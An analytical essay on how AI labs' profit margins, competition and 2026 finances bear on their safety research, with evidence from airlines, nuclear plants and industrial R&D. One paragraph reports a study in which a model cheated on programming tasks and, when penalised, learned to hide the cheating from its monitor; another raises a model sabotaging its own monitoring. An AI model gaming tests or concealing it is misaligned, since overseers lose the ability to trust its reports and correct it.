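| OpenAI, 2025 | Several | Public support for AI |

Of these cases, only AT&T fits. The comparison has limits, because the cases came to light through lawsuits, leaks and historians' work, which more often involve large companies. Small companies may suppress findings just as often. But the cases do show that a company does not need to be dominant to use its veto.

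Competition did not solve the problem, because most of the findings threatened every seller. Evidence that nicotine is addictive would have hurt R.J. Reynolds as well as Philip Morris, so neither had a reason to reveal it. A company gains much more from exposing a fault that only a rival's product has. Even then it may hold back, as DeepMind reportedly did with research on OpenAI's models. In a small industry, each lab may worry that the others would respond by publishing faults in its own models.

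Dominance matters more for how well a firm's veto over its own research works. AT&T controlled the telephone lines, so an independent inventor with a better recorder had few ways to sell it to telephone users. Exxon had no such control over climate science, and universities did the same research. AI labs are somewhere between the two. Anyone can test a model once it is on sale, but outsiders can study an unreleased model only if the lab gives them access. A lab several months ahead of its rivals may hold the only evidence about a new danger during that time.

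Higher margins would therefore have mixed effects on what the public learns. They could pay for more safety research, but they would also give the lab more profit to lose from a damaging result. Thinner margins would not necessarily make a lab more open, since one struggling to raise money may be even less willing to publish bad news about its only product.

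## What safety research in AI labs is for and who pays for it

Much of the safety research in AI labs is product development. Only the part that may never earn the lab money is like the long-horizon research at Bell Labs or PARC. Google DeepMind and Meta can pay for safety research with excess profits from advertising, while OpenAI and Anthropic have so far relied on money from customers and investors.

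### Six kinds of safety research

The table sorts safety research by how soon it pays and who gains. The timings are rough judgements.

| Kind of research | When it pays the lab | Who gains most |
|---|---|---|
| Training models to follow instructions | Within months | The lab and its customers |
| Reliability and misuse safeguards | Within months | Customers and possible victims of misuse |
| Monitoring of AI agents | Within a year or two | The lab, its customers and outsiders |
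| Tests for dangerous capabilities | Seldom directly | The public and governments |
| Interpretability (working out what happens inside a model) | Years, if ever | Every lab and the public |
| Methods for systems whose work people cannot check | Years, if ever | Every lab and the public |

Training models to follow instructions began as alignment research and quickly became part of the product. In 2022 Long Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI asked people to rank a language model's answers, trained a second model to predict the rankings, and trained the first to give answers the second would score highly. People preferred the answers of a small model trained this way to those of the original GPT-3, which was more than 100 times as large. Since a smaller model costs much less to run, even a company with no excess profit would want this research. OpenAI used the same approach to make ChatGPT.

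Safeguards against misuse also help a lab sell its models, but they add to its running costs. In January 2025, Mrinank Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic described filters that check users' requests and the model's answers for help with weapons. In an automated test with 10,000 attempts to get such help, the filters cut the success rate from 86% to 4.4%, but they increased the computing needed by 23.7%. The lab pays for the research once, but the extra computing reduces its gross margin for as long as the filters run.

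Monitoring AI agents is partly a product and partly a public good. Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI reported in March 2025 that one model could catch another cheating on programming tasks by reading its written reasoning. Customers will pay for such monitoring because they do not want agents that fake their results. The researchers also found that when they penalised the model for writing about cheating, it learned to cheat without mentioning it. OpenAI could not sell this finding, but it gave every lab a reason to avoid a seemingly easy fix.

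Tests for dangerous capabilities can cost a lab money when they find one. Before releasing Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, Anthropic ran a trial in which people drafted plans for acquiring biological weapons. Participants with the model scored about 2.5 times as high as those with only the internet. Anthropic could no longer rule out a serious risk, so it released the model with tighter security and stronger filters. The test therefore led to extra costs and no obvious new sales. A lab may still have a business reason to run such tests, since European law requires makers of the most capable models to evaluate those models.

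Interpretability looks more like the basic research at Bell. In March 2025 Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic traced some of the steps a Claude model took to produce its answers. When the model wrote a rhyming couplet, for example, it chose the rhyming word before it began the second line. The method gave a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Knowing how a model rhymes doesn't attract customers, but the same kind of understanding might one day reveal whether a model is deceiving its users.

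Research on systems whose work people cannot check has the least certain payoff. In December 2023 Collin Burns and colleagues at OpenAI studied the problem using a weak AI model as a stand-in for the human supervisor. They trained GPT-4 on answers, including mistakes, from a model about as capable as the much older GPT-2. When they used a method that encouraged GPT-4 to favour its own answers where they differed from the weaker model's, it performed on language tasks at about the level of GPT-3.5, well above the weaker model. The method worked less well on the kind of data that labs use to train chatbots, and nobody knows whether people supervising a much more capable system would get similar results.

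Premise 3, that safety research is the same kind of spending as long-horizon research, is therefore about right for the last two kinds of safety work. It is wrong for training and most safeguards, which resemble the development work that Western Electric paid for. Monitoring and dangerous-capability tests fall in between. Dafoe's narrower definition, which leaves out work that also improves performance, would exclude much of what labs call safety.

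Faster progress in AI may also shorten the wait. In October 2026 Anthropic published its *Form S-1 Registration Statement*, the prospectus for its first public sale of shares, and amended it a week later. *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) quotes the company telling investors that its models "increasingly perform our research, including our safety research". According to *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026), the amended version adds that Anthropic may "imminently" meet its own definition of dramatically accelerated progress due to AI. A lab that relies on models to do research has to know whether their work is sound, so it could come to need methods for checking that work in order to build its next model.

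That gives labs a commercial reason to fund research that looked remote in 2023, but only up to a point. Suppose a method catches 95% of the faulty research that a lab's models produce. That might be enough to keep the products improving, so the lab would have little commercial reason to pay for catching the rest. But if the remaining 5% includes a model sabotaging its own monitoring, outsiders would want the lab to continue the research.

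### Findings that every lab can use

A safety finding that every lab can use is a spillover, which normally makes research less attractive to the company that pays for it. Arora and colleagues found that companies published less after rivals had used their science. The same probably applies to training methods, since a rival that copies one gets a better product. It may not apply to research that prevents accidents, because an accident at one lab could reduce trust in all of them and lead to stricter rules for all.

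Suppose four labs each have a 1% chance of a serious accident per year. An accident at any of them would cost every lab $10 billion. A new method would halve the risk at each lab that uses it.

| Gain from the method, $ million a year | Kept secret | Shared with all four labs |
|---|---|---|
| To the lab that paid for it | 50 | 200 |
| To the other three labs together | 150 | 600 |

If the research costs $100 million a year, it pays off only when the lab shares it. Spillovers to rivals are usually a reason not to fund research, but in this case they give the lab a reason to share its method for free. Anthropic did something like this in 2025, when it released tools that let other researchers trace the steps inside open models.

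However, sharing does not settle who should pay, because each lab would gain most if another did the research. The labs would also leave harm to outsiders out of their calculations. If an accident would cost outsiders $100 billion, the shared method is worth another $2 billion a year to them, and the lab that paid for it gets only about 7% of the total benefit. Anthropic warned investors that the whole insurance industry might lack the capacity to cover a catastrophic AI incident. A company cannot lose more than it owns, so it has too little reason to prevent larger losses.

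### Safety as a selling point

If customers pay more for a safer model, a lab can fund safety research without excess profit. Anthropic has made competing on safety part of its strategy. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) quotes a spokesperson who said the company wants to "make safety something on which AI companies compete".

Customers can judge some kinds of safety much better than others. A bank that buys an AI agent will notice if the agent deletes files or leaks data, and may change supplier. The bank cannot easily judge research on systems that do not exist yet, and would gain little from that research as a customer. So competition on safety will probably favour the kinds customers can see, along with anything that makes a company look careful.

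Prices roughly indicate how much customers will pay. *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports that price cuts and contractual discounts lowered Anthropic's revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters of 2026. *The big takeaways and big questions from Anthropic's S-1* (Kahn, 2026) mentions a report that OpenAI was winning customers by undercutting Anthropic. A reputation for safety evidently did not free Anthropic from competing on price, though it may have let the company charge more than it otherwise could.

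Taking a position on safety grounds can also lose a company sales. Anthropic refused to let the US government use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. In February 2026 President Trump said he had ordered federal agencies to stop using them, and the Department of War then labelled the company a supply-chain risk. Anthropic mostly won in a district court in August, but an appeals court upheld the label in September. The company told investors that the dispute might lead other customers to delay purchases or go elsewhere. The refusal shows that Anthropic would give up some revenue for its principles, but it is little evidence of the commercial value of research, because it was a decision about how models are used.

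Safety research also helps labs recruit. Nolan reports that most of Anthropic's early employees came from the AI safety community, and some of them would probably not have joined an ordinary technology company. Scott Stern found that biologists accepted lower pay to do more science, and safety researchers may likewise accept lower pay to work on safety. This benefit depends on safety researchers trusting the lab. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who left Anthropic in September 2026 over safety concerns, joined more than 100 protesters outside its headquarters on the day its shares began trading. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, told Nolan that Anthropic "is absolutely not the voice of the AI safety community".

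### Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI

Premise 4 is that AI labs pay for safety research with excess profits. It fits Google DeepMind well, since the lab depends on a parent company with an operating margin above 30%. Meta is in a similar position, with a 2024 operating profit of about $69 billion on revenue of about $165 billion, nearly all from advertising.

Meta has excess profit but is not a leader in safety. In the summer of 2025, a panel assembled by the Future of Life Institute, a charity that campaigns for stricter control of AI, graded the leading companies' safety practices. Anthropic got the best grade, a C+, while OpenAI got a C, Google DeepMind a C−, and Meta a D. The panel graded policies and openness as well as research, and four companies are too few for a statistical test. Still, if safety research mainly needed excess profit, Meta should have done much better than Anthropic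 and OpenAI, which were losing money at the time.

OpenAI fits premise 4 worst, because it relies on investors to cover its losses. The newsletter Augment Pulse cites a report that OpenAI's revenue was about $5.7 billion in the first quarter of 2026, or nearly $23 billion a year. At that rate, the $14 billion loss it projected for 2026 would mean costs of about $37 billion. If OpenAI paid for everything from the same pool of money, investors would cover about $38 of every $100 it spent on safety research. Their share would be smaller if revenue grew and the loss stayed the same.

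### Anthropic's accounts

Anthropic's finances are harder to classify because its revenue now roughly covers its running costs. Fortune had reported projections that the company would break even in 2028. It made an operating profit in the second quarter of 2026, then returned to a loss. The table uses figures from the prospectus and its amendment, with the first quarter calculated by subtraction.

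| Anthropic, 2026 | January–March | April–June | July–September |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue, $ billion | 4.7 | 11.6 | 17.0 |
| Operating profit or loss, $ billion | −1.7 | 1.0 | −0.6 |
| Standard operating margin | −35% | 8% | −3% |
| Adjusted operating margin | – | 19% | 15% |

Press accounts gave Anthropic's third-quarter margin as −3%, 11% and 15%. The −3% is the standard measure, which counts every operating cost. The 15% is Anthropic's adjusted measure, which leaves out $1.07 billion of pay in shares and $1.96 billion of non-cash charitable contributions, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports Negative 3% GAAP Margin After Stock Compensation and Related Expenses* (2026). Adding both back turns the loss of $0.57 billion into a profit of $2.46 billion, or 15% of revenue. The 11%, which the blogger Mowshowitz gives in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), is an earlier adjusted margin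 that came from Bloomberg before Anthropic published the quarter's full results. The amended prospectus replaces it with 15%.

The standard margin is the better measure of whether customers are paying for safety research, but it should exclude the charitable charges, which came from matching employees' donations and have nothing to do with running an AI lab. Without those charges, Anthropic would have made an operating profit of about $1.4 billion, or 8% of revenue. Pay in shares should still count as a cost of research, because researchers would want more cash without it.

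The net losses are much less important, even though they are much larger. *Anthropic's S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue* (Nolan, 2026) reports a net loss of $80.7 billion for the first half of the year, and the third quarter added another $23.3 billion. Most of this came from convertible notes, which are loans that the lender can exchange for shares. As investors came to think Anthropic was worth more, the notes rose in value, and the company recorded the increase as a loss. Suppose a lender pays $1 billion for notes that convert into 10 million shares. If the shares rise from $100 to $300, the notes are worth $3 billion, and the company records a $2 billion loss without paying anybody.

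Anthropic blamed the third-quarter operating loss on the charitable charges and on $5 billion of computing rented at short notice, which cost much more than computing under its long-term contracts.

Anthropic's finances look better when measured by cash. Its operations generated $3.9 billion of free cash flow in the first half of 2026, so customers paid for everything the company did in that period, including safety research. By Mowshowitz's count, Anthropic had raised $141 billion from investors and still had $131 billion of it.

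That does not mean Anthropic has spare cash, because it has to keep buying computing to compete. Press accounts differ on how much it has spent. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026) gives $8.9 billion for the first half of the year, while Kahn gives $5.6 billion. Kahn also writes that by June Anthropic earned more than $2 for every dollar it spent on computing, a 50% improvement in one quarter. Those two facts imply spending of about $5.5 billion in the second quarter and almost exactly $8.9 billion in the half, so Kahn's lower figure probably covers only the second quarter.

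Josh You of the research group Epoch AI estimates in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that the cost then rose again, to nearly $10 billion in the third quarter. Revenue per dollar of computing therefore fell to about $1.70. Anthropic has also signed purchase commitments and leases worth about $895 billion, almost all for computing and infrastructure. Spread evenly over twenty years, that would be $45 billion a year, slightly more than it spends now, but many of the payments are probably due much earlier.

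Whether Anthropic earns excess profit depends on how much capital its investors need a return on. Its third-quarter operating profit was $1.4 billion, excluding the charitable charges, and we can assume that investors require a return of 12% a year, or 3% a quarter.

| Third quarter of 2026, $ billion | On all money raised | On money already spent |
|---|---|---|
| Capital | 141 | about 10 |
| Return investors require | 4.2 | 0.3 |
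| Operating profit without charitable charges | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| Excess profit | −2.8 | 1.1 |

The calculation based on all the money raised is probably more accurate, because investors put the whole sum at risk and Anthropic needs large reserves to sign computing contracts on this scale. But it leaves out the interest earned on unspent money, and one quarter is too short to show what a company growing this fast will earn. Anthropic does not clearly have excess profits, and a year earlier, when quarterly revenue was only $1.4 billion, there was little reason to ask whether it did.

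The order of events also counts against premise 4. AT&T, IBM and Xerox built their famous laboratories after they were profitable, whereas Anthropic had a safety team before it had a product, when investors were its only source of money.

### What labs disclose about safety spending

None of the four companies appears to publish how much money, staff or computing it devotes to safety research. Reports on Anthropic's prospectus detail its computing, share-based pay and charitable charges, but none of these figures separates safety from other work. Anthropic has more than 5,000 employees, according to Nolan, but that total does not show how many work on safety.

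Only partial figures exist. In 2024 researchers at Google DeepMind wrote that its team for the safety and alignment of advanced AI had grown by 39% in 2023 and by 37% so far in 2024, but they did not give its size. OpenAI promised a fifth of its computing to one safety team in 2023, but that does not establish how much it spent. Total research spending is not a good measure of safety spending either. SAN's *Going public puts Anthropic’s safety mission under new pressure*, which appeared before the share sale, reports that Anthropic put almost all its revenue into research and development, compared with up to 15% at Google. Most of that would have gone on building and training models.

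Even a rough estimate of what safety research costs depends heavily on how much computing it uses. Suppose 5% of Anthropic's staff, or 250 people, do safety research at a cost of $1 million each, and they use 2% of its computing. At the third-quarter rate, the total would be about $1 billion a year, or 1.5% of revenue. If they used 10% of the computing instead, it would be over $4 billion, or about 6% of revenue. Headcount alone would be misleading, since a team can keep all its people and lose most of its computing.

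The labs would also have to agree on what to count. A lab could report a much larger safety budget if it included all training in following instructions than if it counted only interpretability and methods for systems whose work people can't check. Separate figures for each of the six kinds of safety research would be more useful than a total. Without them, nobody outside the labs can test premise 4 directly or tell whether a fall in margins has reduced the research.

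### Investors' money as an advance on profit

Defenders of premise 4 can reply that investors pay for research now because they expect excess profits later, so the research still depends on excess profits, but on future ones.

The price of Anthropic's shares supports part of this. Scripps News' *Anthropic prices its IPO at $83 per share* (2026) reports that the offering in November valued the company at $1.5 trillion. The offering raised $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). Existing shareholders were selling some of the shares, so investors had put at most about $222 billion into Anthropic altogether. A company expected to earn only an ordinary return on its capital would be worth roughly that much. Some of the remaining $1.3 trillion reflects models and know-how that Anthropic built with earlier research spending,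 but most of it probably reflects hope of profits well above the ordinary return.

High profits later need not be excess profits, though. Suppose investors put $100 billion into each of ten labs, and five years later nine have failed and one is worth $1.5 trillion. The investors as a group have turned $1 trillion into $1.5 trillion, an ordinary return of about 8% a year, even though the survivor looks extremely profitable on its own. They funded all ten labs in the hope of profits like the survivor's, so a government that took those profits away would discourage the next round of investment.

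A lab that needs new money every year depends on what investors expect today. If investors decided that cheap rivals would keep margins thin for good, OpenAI would have trouble paying for research long before any shortfall in profits. American electric utilities cut their research in a similar way, sometimes when they only expected restructuring.

The effect could come much later for a lab that already has the money. Nolan reports that Anthropic was worth about $1.76 trillion at the end of its first day of trading and closer to $1 trillion nine days later. That fall did not reduce the cash Anthropic had already raised, because shareholders cannot ask for their money back. A safety programme costing $1 billion a year would use less than 1% of the $131 billion each year, if the money were not spent on computing contracts first.

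A falling share price could still affect safety researchers through their pay. At the end of September, Anthropic had $32.3 billion of employee share awards that it had not yet counted as a cost, an average of about $6.5 million across 5,000 employees. If the shares lose half their value, employees lose a large part of their expected pay even if the research budget stays the same, and some may leave for a lab with better prospects.

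Investors' expectations also matter less if investors do not control the spending. According to Anthropic's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the founders hold 50.1% of shareholder votes on most matters. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which has no financial stake in the company, generally elects a majority of the directors. Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, which must balance shareholders' interests against those of the people it affects and its stated purpose of developing AI responsibly. Its managers can therefore keep paying for research that shareholders would rather cut, as IBM's managers may have done with the microscope.

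These arrangements protect the managers' choices rather than the research. Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks like a good governance body but not a safety body, and notes that the founders and employees together can overrule it. He also thinks the prospectus understates how much Anthropic would give up for safety, perhaps because the company wants to look normal to investors. The stated purpose does not set a minimum for safety spending, so the founders themselves could cut the research if they decided that keeping up with rivals mattered more.

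## What firms cut when profits fall

When money runs short, companies tend to cut research much more than development, and some also become less careful about physical safety. They usually keep spending on things they couldn't neglect without soon losing revenue. AI labs do not publish what they spend on safety research, so the best evidence on premise 5, that safety research would shrink if profit margins fell, comes from other industries. Safety research has an uncertain payoff, like ordinary research, and is meant to prevent harm, like physical safety measures. It also resembles voluntary good works, such as cutting pollution further than the law requires, because much of the benefit goes to people outside the company.

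### Research before development

Companies mostly pay for research with their own cash or by selling shares, because lenders find research hard to judge and cannot seize much if it fails. *Financing R&D and Innovation* (Hall and Lerner, 2009) reports that even large, established firms prefer internal funds and manage their cash flow to secure them. *Financing Innovation and Growth* (Brown, Fazzari and Petersen, 2009) estimates that cash flow and new share sales had significant effects on research and development (R&D) at young American high-tech firms, but not at mature ones. The effects at young firms were large enough to explain most of the 1990s boom in R&D spending. *The sensitivity of R&D investments to cash flows* (Cincera, Ravet and Veugelers, 2015) reports a similar difference between younger and older companies among the world's biggest R&D spenders.

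*Research and/or Development?* (Mezzanotti and Simcoe, 2024) uses the 2008 financial crisis to separate the effect of cash from that of expected return. Companies often repay a loan that comes due by taking out a new one. New loans were scarce and expensive in 2008, so a company with a lot of debt due that year ran short of money for reasons that had little to do with its research.

The study compares about 1,100 large American companies by the ratio of their long-term debt due in 2008 to their cash. A company with $60 million due and $100 million in cash has a ratio of 0.6, and one with $10 million due and the same cash has a ratio of 0.1. The table shows the estimated effect of having a ratio 0.5 higher than other companies in the same industry.

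| Outcome | Effect |
|---|---|
| All research and development, 2008 | −8% |
| Research, 2008 | −14% |
| Development, 2008 | −1.5% (could be zero) |
| Scientists and engineers employed, 2008 | −10% |
| Citations to the company's new patents, over three to five years | −16% to −19% |

In dollars, research fell about four times as much as development, even though development had made up 74% of American companies' research and development spending in 2007. The companies that cut did not catch up in 2009. Most of the effect came from companies with heavy debts or little cash, so spare cash protected research.

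Research may be easier to cut because it takes longer to pay off. In a simple model that Mezzanotti and Simcoe describe, a firm's ratio of research to development settles at β^k × α/γ, where α and γ are the productivity of research and development, k is how many more years research takes than development, and β is 1/(1 + r), with r the interest rate. If research takes five years longer, a permanent rise in the interest rate from 5% to 15% lowers the ratio by 37%.

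The results fit this explanation only partly. Companies cut applied research at least as much as basic research, even though basic research usually takes longest to earn a return. The estimated effect on applied research was about 50% larger. Companies in the life sciences and chemicals, where research tends to be slow, hardly cut research at all.

Rivalry seems to explain more. When other companies with similar patents were short of money, a company cut its own development but not its research. A one standard deviation increase in those companies' exposure to the crisis lowered its development by 16%. Companies apparently keep up development because their rivals do, and feel less pressure to do so when their rivals are short of money.

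Companies that had earned higher operating margins before the crisis cut research more sharply than others and increased development. Mezzanotti and Simcoe think these companies were protecting products that already sold well, much as Google moved researchers to Gemini to protect search. This is a serious problem for the view that protecting margins protects research, because a high margin gives a company more money but also more reason to spend it defending what it already sells.

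Much smaller companies also cut research more than development. *Industrial Research versus Development Investment* (Czarnitzki, Hottenrott and Thorwarth, 2009) studied 952 companies in Flanders, Belgium, half of them with about 54 employees or fewer. For each €1 million less in working capital (cash and other short-term assets minus short-term debts), a typical company spent about €64,000 less on research and €24,000 less on development. Companies with more debt also spent less on research, but debt had no clear effect on development spending.

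These are associations, and good management may explain both a company's healthy finances and its good laboratory. When Czarnitzki and colleagues controlled for lasting differences between companies, the effect on research remained, but the effect on development became too small to distinguish from zero. Government grants for basic research roughly cancelled the effect of working capital on research, though companies that win grants may be unusual to begin with.

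### More cash after a stock-market listing

Bernstein (2015) found in *Does Going Public Affect Innovation?* that the quality of a company's own inventions falls after it goes public. Companies usually raise a large amount of cash when they go public, so the decline suggests that the quality of their research depends on more than cash.

Companies often go public just after a breakthrough, when their next inventions would probably be less impressive even if they stayed private. Bernstein therefore compared companies that went public with companies that applied to do so but withdrew. Withdrawals could still reflect a company's prospects, so he used changes in the NASDAQ index during the two months after each application. A fall in the index makes withdrawal more likely, but should have little to do with how inventive a company will be over the next five years relative to others in its field.

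Suppose 90 of every 100 companies that apply to go public do so if the market rises after they apply, and 70 of every 100 do so if it falls. Over the next five years, the average citation score for patents is 1.4 among companies that applied before a rise and 1.5 among those that applied before a fall. If the 20 extra listings per 100 companies explain the whole difference of 0.1, going public lowers a company's average score by 0.5.

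Andrews (2013), writing for Stanford's business school, reports that Bernstein's study covered nearly 2,000 companies and almost 40,000 patents. Citations per patent fell by about 40% in the five years after listing, while companies that stayed private continued as before. Inventors were about 18% more likely to leave a company that listed, and the quality of patents by those who stayed fell by 48%. An early draft (Bernstein 2011) put the overall fall at about 50% and found no change in the number of patents. Newly listed companies seem to have kept inventing at the same rate but chosen safer projects.

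Newly listed companies also bought more inventions from outside. In the draft, acquired patents made up more than a fifth of such a company's patents within five years, and were of higher quality than the ones it produced itself. A company with money can buy research instead of doing it, as Salant argued about monopolists.

Quality may have fallen partly because shareholders were impatient. The fall was smaller when the chief executive also chaired the board, and so had more freedom to ignore the stock market. But Bernstein could not rule out that quality fell because inventors who had just become rich from their shares had less reason to stay or to try something difficult.

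The result matters for newly listed Anthropic, but it doesn't show that stock markets are bad for research in general. Bernstein (2012) points out in *IPOs and Innovation* that the chance to list later may encourage people to start inventive companies. In an earlier version of their paper, Mezzanotti and Simcoe (2023) cite evidence that listed companies devote a larger share of their research and development to research than private ones do. That evidence and the result could both be true if listed companies do more research but choose less adventurous projects.

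### Airlines

The International AI Safety Report used early airlines as its example of thin margins leading to poor safety. *Profitability and Product Quality* (Rose, 1990) tested the idea on 35 large American airlines from 1957 to 1986. Rose compared each airline's accident rate with its operating margin in the previous year, because a crash would reduce profit in the year it happened. She controlled for flight length, experience, foreign and Alaskan flights, and industry-wide changes such as better aircraft.

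An operating margin 7.6 percentage points higher was associated with 7.4% fewer accidents, or 3.17 per million departures instead of 3.42. This estimate is only weakly significant, but the effect was larger and clearer when Rose compared each airline with itself over time. The link is therefore unlikely to arise because some airlines have managers who are good at both profit and safety.

The average effect conceals large differences by firm size. The table shows the effect of a margin one percentage point lower, with ranges that cover the results of Rose's different methods. An incident is a hazard that causes no serious injury or damage.

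| Airlines | Accidents, 1957–86 | Reported incidents, 1981–86 |
|---|---|---|
| Smaller | +2.0% to +2.8% | +4% to +8% |
| Medium-sized | +0.4% to +1.8% | +1.9% to +2.7% |
| Large | −0.2% to +0.7% | −1.4% to −0.7% |

Accidents are too rare to show on their own that the effect differs by airline size, but the incident figures show it much more clearly. Airlines may not report every incident, but if struggling airlines report a smaller share of them, the true effect at small and medium-sized airlines is even larger than the table shows.

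Rose suggests that regulators may watch the largest airlines more closely, or that those airlines can raise money more easily. Stronger competition did not obviously make flying more dangerous, since her data show no increase in accident risk after the government stopped controlling American air fares and routes in 1978.

A later study of 133 American airlines from 1990 to 2007, by Peter Madsen of Brigham Young University, found that they were safest when their profits were much better or much worse than in the recent past. According to BYU, each 10% gap between an airline's profit and its target, in either direction, lowered the likelihood of an accident by 7%. Airlines close to their target may cut back on safety to reach it, whereas those far below it have less to gain from doing so. If so, a small fall in profits could be more dangerous than a large one.

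### Factories and nuclear plants

In a 2016 paper, Jonathan Cohn and Malcolm Wardlaw found a similar link between money and safety in other workplaces by matching American companies' finances with government records of injuries at their sites. Injury rates rose with a company's debt. They also rose after a company lost cash and fell after it gained cash. Cohn and Wardlaw used several methods to check that finances were affecting safety, since bad management could also explain why a company had both heavy debts and many accidents.

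Higher injury rates also substantially reduced the companies' value. Neglecting safety therefore hurt owners as well as workers, which suggests that the companies that did so lacked the money for worthwhile precautions. But the savings came immediately, while some of the costs, such as higher insurance premiums, came later.

Evidence from nuclear power points the other way. After some states opened their electricity markets to competition, regulated utilities sold about half of America's commercial reactors to independent companies, which had to earn their revenue in the market. In a 2014 paper, Catherine Hausman compared the sold reactors with those that utilities kept, before and after the sales, on several measures of safety. She reported that safety did not deteriorate at the sold reactors, and improved on some measures, even though they produced more electricity.

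A likely reason is that a competitive plant loses money as soon as it shuts down. A 1,000-megawatt reactor produces 24,000 megawatt-hours a day, so at $40 per megawatt-hour, an unplanned shutdown costs the owner about $1 million a day. A regulated utility could often buy replacement power and recover the cost from its customers. Regular maintenance prevents both accidents and shutdowns, so the new owners had a stronger reason to do it.

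The same restructuring led utilities to cut their research. The contrast is useful because the industry and reform were the same, but a utility loses money the day a neglected reactor stops, while neglecting research might not cost it anything for years.

### Good works

Companies also do good works that no law requires, and economists disagree about whether spare cash or competition encourages them. In 2012 Harrison Hong, Jeffrey Kubik and José Scheinkman studied the internet boom of the late 1990s, when high share prices made it easy to raise money. Companies that had been short of money temporarily improved their social responsibility scores relative to other companies. The economists concluded that managers value good works and pay for more of them when they can afford to.

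Caroline Flammer, by contrast, found in 2015 that American manufacturers became more socially responsible after large cuts in import tariffs. Such cuts expose manufacturers to cheaper foreign goods, which should reduce their margins. Flammer compared manufacturers in industries that had large tariff cuts between 1992 and 2005 with similar companies in other industries. She argued that the manufacturers facing more imports were trying to distinguish themselves from foreign rivals.

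Both findings could be right. Suppose a clothing company pays for a well-publicised ban on child labour and an unadvertised river clean-up. If cheap imports arrive, it spends more on the ban because that may help it keep customers. If money runs short while competition stays the same, it drops the clean-up. Scores that combine many kinds of good work would rise in the first case and fall in the second. This explanation is a guess, because these scores do not show which good works customers noticed.

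### What makes spending safe from cuts

Most of these results fit the rule that firms protect spending when neglecting it would quickly cost them money, and are more likely to cut it when the harm would come much later or fall on others. The rule comes from the studies in the table, so their agreement with it is only modest support.

| Spending | What neglect costs the firm | Result | Does the rule fit? |
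|---|---|---|---|
| Development | Ground lost to rivals, soon | Hardly cut | Yes |
| Research | Fewer new products, years later | Cut sharply | Mostly |
| Safety at smaller airlines | A possible crash, at any time | More accidents | Poorly |
| Workplace safety | Some injury costs, partly delayed | More injuries | Mostly |
| Reliability of nuclear plants | Lost revenue, the same day | Safety held up or improved | Yes |
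| Good works | Lost customers, if they notice | Rose with cash and with competition | Unclear |

The rule does not fit smaller airlines well, because a crash is immediate, public and extremely expensive. A company can lose no more than it is worth, which gives AI labs too little reason to prevent a catastrophe and may explain the smaller airlines too. Suppose maintenance costing $2 million a year prevents a 1% annual chance of a crash that would cost $500 million. An airline worth $2 billion avoids an average loss of $5 million a year, so the maintenance is worth buying. An airline worth only $50 million would go bankrupt after the crash, so its owners avoid an average loss of just $500,000 a year and would do better to skip the maintenance. Thin margins can therefore weaken a company's incentive to prevent a disaster even when it can afford to.

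The rule also wrongly predicts that companies short of money would cut basic research more than applied research. This may be because companies find the two hard to tell apart when they fill in a survey, or because they were already doing so little basic research that they had little left to cut. A shortage of money can't explain Bernstein's result, since newly listed companies had more money and still chose less ambitious projects. The pressure on them came from what shareholders and managers wanted.

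Even the nuclear result supports the rule only for common problems that shut a plant down. A precaution that matters only in a meltdown does nothing for daily revenue, and American law limits how much a plant's owner would have to pay for the damage. If the rule holds, a competitive owner short of money would neglect such precautions. Hausman's measures could reveal little about this, because no American reactor melted down in the years she studied.

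## What thinner margins would do to safety research in AI labs

Thinner margins probably wouldn't end safety research at AI labs, but they could leave it with less computing power and make the labs less willing to delay a release when researchers find a problem. Premise 5 doesn't fit the record so far well, since OpenAI closed safety teams while investors were generous and tightened its safety rules while making large losses. However, no leading lab has yet had thin margins and reluctant investors at the same time.

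### Pressure on margins in 2026

In June 2026, *OpenAI could cut ChatGPT prices to win you over from Claude* (Bonggolto, 2026) relayed a newspaper report that OpenAI was considering steep price cuts to win business customers back from Anthropic. *OpenAI and Anthropic cut their LLM prices by up to 80%* (Woolf, 2026) lists the price cuts that followed.

| Date in 2026 | Price change |
|---|---|
| 30 July | OpenAI cuts the price of GPT-5.6 Luna, a small model, by 80% |
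| 21 August | OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 Sol, a larger model, by about 20% for three months |
| 1 September | Anthropic releases Fable 5.1, which costs 75% less than Fable 5 for text the model has already read |
| 22 September | Anthropic releases Opus 5.5 at 20% below Opus 5, and OpenAI releases GPT-6 Sol at half the discounted price of GPT-5.6 Sol |

The September price cut to Fable was larger than it looks, because a coding agent reprocesses the whole conversation at every step, so nearly all its input is repeated text. Woolf calculates that the cut made the model 70–75% cheaper to use.

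Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, add to the pressure on prices. Woolf notes that without the 80% cut, Luna would have been worse value than a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Patience (2026) argues in *Patience on AI* that open-weight models limit what the labs can charge even if few customers switch to them. In *What AI slowdown?*, Ara Kharazian, an economist at the payments company Ramp, told Nolan (2026) that the price war was making it harder for both labs to profit from AI.

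Some of the cuts reflect lower costs. Anthropic said that Opus 5.5 takes less computing to run than Opus 5 and that it was passing the saving on. Between the second and third quarters, Anthropic lost $600 million to price cuts and discounts, only about 3.4% of what its third-quarter revenue would otherwise have been. But Opus 5.5 came out eight days before the quarter ended, so most of the effect of its lower price will show up later.

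Anthropic's costs are much harder to reduce than its prices. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the company had promised to buy at least $475 billion of cloud computing, and must pay for much of it even if it doesn't use it. About 80% of its revenue comes from businesses that pay according to use, and many of them can cut back or leave at short notice. In June its customers had signed contracts for only about $10.8 billion of future purchases, or $1 for every $44 of promised cloud spending. This ratio exaggerates the mismatch, because the cloud commitments cover many more years than the customers' contracts.

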